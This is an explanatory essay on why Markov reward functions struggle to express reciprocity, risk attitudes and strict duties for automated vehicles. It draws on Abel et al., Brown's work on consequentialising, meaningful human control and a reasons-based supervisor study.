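A reward that depends only on vehicles' current positions and speeds cannot capture the rule that drivers take turns at a merge. Suppose an automated car reaches the point where another lane ends, and a driver in that lane is waiting to merge. The car should yield if the last vehicle through came from its own lane, and go if it came from the ending lane. The positions and speeds can be identical in both cases, so a reward that favors one action over the other will favor the same action in both, and the car will behave wrongly in one of them.

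*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. The result holds whether the designer specifies the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

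Another of their examples resembles turn-taking. In driving terms, a road has two merges and the car should yield at exactly one of them, no matter which. Let y₁ and g₁ be the rewards for yielding and going at the first merge, and y₂ and g₂ those at the second. Then

$$(y_1 + g_2) + (g_1 + y_2) = (y_1 + y_2) + (g_1 + g_2)$$

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones (always yielding and always going). The sums are equal, so the designer cannot pick numbers that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

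Tasks that no reward can express are not rare, at least in small artificial worlds. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets are a poor sample of what people care about, so the experiment cannot show how many human values have this problem.

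Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, provided that the environment is finite and fully known. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A developer could therefore find a suitable reward for each city even though no single reward works for the whole fleet.

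Using several reward functions at once removes the difficulty. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of them can pick out any set of policies that never choose at random. On the road with two merges, one reward could count how often the car yields and another how often it goes, and the designer could require each count to be at least 1. This replaces a single total with two constraints, and Bowling and colleagues note that such schemes break at least one of their conditions.

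### What a longer memory costs

The simpler fix, which the earlier turn-taking penalty relies on, is to add "who went last" to the state. Yesterday's merge and today's are then different states, so they can have different rewards.

The same repair works for some attitudes to risk. Suppose a passenger wants a predictable journey, and scores a policy by its average total points minus λ times the variance. The car first meets a traffic light that is equally likely to be green, worth 1 point, or red, worth 0. It then takes either a fast road for 1 point or a slow road for 0. Always taking the fast road scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Taking the slow road after a green light and the fast road after a red one always totals 1 point, so the variance is zero and the score is 1. This policy scores higher if λ is above 2, although few passengers would want the car to take the slow road because the light was green.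 The car has to remember the light to follow it.

Each yes-or-no fact the car has to remember doubles the number of states in its model. Thornton's preliminary crosswalk model had fewer than 3,000 states. If the car also had to remember which of two lanes each of the last ten vehicles came from, the model would have 1,024 times as many, or about 2.7 million. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as a reason to doubt that a program could learn from rewards based on whole histories.

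Designers can save space by storing a summary. A count of how many of the last ten vehicles came from the ending lane has only 11 possible values, but it is the same whether the two lanes alternated or five vehicles from the ending lane pushed through together before five from the other lane. In choosing what the summary leaves out, designers are therefore partly deciding what reciprocity means.

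Relying on memory also causes problems beyond computation. A car that joins the queue late may not have seen who went last, so it has to act on a probability. To return a driver's courtesy a week later, a car would need to recognise that driver, probably by storing number plates, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

Abel and colleagues thus show a limit on what a reward can express using a given description of the situation. A reward based only on positions and speeds cannot express reciprocity, but adding one fact to the description is enough for most everyday turn-taking.

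### Breaking a rule now to prevent more breaches later

A duty forbids an act even when doing it once would prevent several acts of the same kind. In 1974, the political philosopher Robert Nozick called such duties side constraints. He contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would require violating one right to prevent two violations.

Suppose a robotaxi company could prevent two illegal passes of stopped school buses next month by letting one car pass a bus illegally today to collect training data. If each pass carries a penalty of 100, the total is 100 if the car passes the bus today and 200 if it doesn't, so a controller that minimises the total penalty passes the bus. Raising the penalty to a million doesn't change the choice, because the totals become one million and two million. A higher penalty was enough to make the car obey in the earlier stop-sign example, but no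 penalty is high enough here because it applies to both options.

Philosophers have a general reply called consequentialising. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory and build them into the act's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. That alone does not help with the school bus, since two bad outcomes are still worse than one.

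The usual refinement ranks outcomes from the point of view of whoever is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which they keep theirs. Similarly, a car whose reward counts only its own traffic violations would not swerve across a double yellow line to stop two other drivers from illegally passing a school bus.

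All the breaches in the company's case are its own, so the ranking has to depend on time as well as on the agent. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* defends constraints that are relative to both. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* argues for the opposite conclusion, that people have a duty to commit some violations now if that is the only way to avoid committing a larger number later. If that conclusion is correct, a simple penalty gives the right answer about the bus, even if the answer is uncomfortable.

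An engineer who holds the stricter view could set a penalty of 1,000 for a breach in the step the car is about to carry out and 100 for each breach it predicts later. Passing the bus now then carries a penalty of 1,000 and not passing carries 200, so the car doesn't pass. When the later buses arrive, passing them carries a penalty of 1,000 too. But no single reward function allows the same breach to have a penalty of 100 when it is predicted and 1,000 when it is about to happen. The car may also make plans that rely on a later breach, fail to carry them out, and get stuck. Removing the forbidden action from the car's options achieves the same thing with less trouble, and the planner can still maximise a reward over the options that remain.

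### Limits of consequentialising

Brown argues that some moral theories cannot be put in consequentialist form. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if it leads to the best available world. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions, and he finds familiar moral views that violate each one.

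Agent neutrality means that any two agents who face the same possible outcomes have the same right choices. Side constraints violate this condition, because if only car 1 breaks the law in one outcome and only car 2 breaks it in the other, each car should choose the outcome in which it obeys the law. Brown argues that ranking outcomes differently for each agent abandons the idea of a single good for everyone to maximise, but Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that constraints are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone. The dispute matters less to engineers, because they can give each car a reward that counts only its own conduct.

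Brown's next condition is that some available act is always right. A theory with absolute prohibitions can violate this condition, for example if a car's brakes have failed and it can only choose which of two people to hit. A reward function will still give one action the highest score or score both equally. This isn't a defect in a controller, because the car has to do something. But the company would be wrong to take the top score as proof that it owed the injured person nothing.

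The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right in another situation where x is available. Brown shows that a rule that accepts any option at least 80% as good as the best one breaks this condition. A car might use this rule to decide how much room to leave a cyclist. On a wide road where the car could leave 1.5, 1.25 or 1 metre, it must leave at least 1.2 metres, so 1 metre is wrong. On a narrower road where it could leave only 1.25 or 1 metre, the minimum falls to 1 metre, so 1 metre is acceptable. No single ranking of gaps gives both results. An engineer can fix this by recording the widest available gap in the state.

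The objection from constraints therefore shows that a fixed penalty for each breach, however large, cannot express a strict duty. A more complex score can imitate many duties, but a constraint is usually the better tool for a car.

Even a ranking of outcomes that perfectly imitates a duty-based theory captures only which acts are right, not why. Brown sets aside the question of why, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a purely practical use of the method that does the same. Seth Lazar rewrites his duty-based theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain, which doesn't require the ranking to explain why an act is right. Engineers who write a duty as a penalty use the method in much the same way.

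### Slowing down because of tyre wear

Suppose a town paves its crosswalks with rough stone. One car's reward function has a term for tyre wear but none for pedestrians, so the car slows to 4 m/s on rough stone. It looks considerate to someone crossing. Another car slows because its reward function has a term for pedestrians. The speeds in this example are invented.

| Situation | Speed of the tyre-wear car | Speed of the pedestrian-aware car |
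|---|---|---|
| Rough stone, someone crossing | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Rough stone, nobody crossing | 4 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Smooth surface, someone crossing | 10 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Smooth surface, nobody crossing | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

The cars behave identically in the first row, but if the town resurfaces its crosswalks, one of them becomes dangerous. The objection is that a car can act rightly without respecting anyone, and that we cannot tell from a high return whether it respects people.

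Meaningful human control, an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, is one way to make this precise. It requires people to remain in control of automated systems and morally responsible for what the systems do. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects.

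Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature. Someone who changes jobs only when the new salary is higher tracks money, whatever they say about the work. By this test, the first car tracks the paving, while the second tracks the presence of pedestrians, which is much closer to their reason for wanting it to slow down.

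Including a term for pedestrians does not guarantee tracking. If training includes only the situations in the first and last rows, the two policies in the table drive identically and earn the same return under any reward function, so the learning algorithm may produce either one. Abel and colleagues point out more generally that no reward can rank one policy above another if they differ only in situations that never arise. Developers therefore have to include the situations in the middle rows in training and testing.

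Even if a car passes in all four rows, part of the objection remains, because software that responds correctly to pedestrians still has no attitude towards them. Respect in that sense has to come from people, which is why the tracing condition requires a person. An engineer who put in the pedestrian term, knows what it protects and can predict its effects satisfies the condition far better than a team that found a working setting by trial and error, because the engineer has an understanding that no reward term can supply.

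### A supervisor that checks people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, tried to build tracking into a car. Their supervisor runs alongside an ordinary planner. At every moment it gives the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver scores from 0 to 1, like those in the earlier method for scoring trajectories. The cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 metres, and falls further after 5 seconds at that distance. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, and after t seconds it is

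$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2(t - 10)}$$

If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner find a new trajectory. In a simulation without the supervisor, the car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The planner temporarily lowered the penalty for entering the other lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds.

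This example is a single simulated overtaking manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values. It signals that somebody's reasons are not being satisfied, and leaves the planner to decide what to do. Here the designers had already settled that by letting the planner relax the traffic rule. By the paper's formula, the policymaker's score drops below 0.7 once the car is about 1.8 metres over the line, so a wide overtaking manoeuvre would activate the trigger again.

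The supervisor also accounts for people's reasons only by measuring distances and times. A cyclist who waves the car past and one who is frightened get the same score at the same distance. These scores have the same weaknesses as any other proxy, and the minimum of 0.7 is a constraint added to a cost function. The supervisor does improve on a single total by recording whose score fell too low, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

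Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes from expert interviews that human reasons depend on context and do not work as fixed values or isolated cost terms. His dissertation also reports driving-simulator experiments in which recorded behaviour captured some aspects of tracking but could not establish tracing. To check tracing, such as whether anyone at a company understands why its cars slow down for pedestrians, a regulator will have to ask the people who work there.
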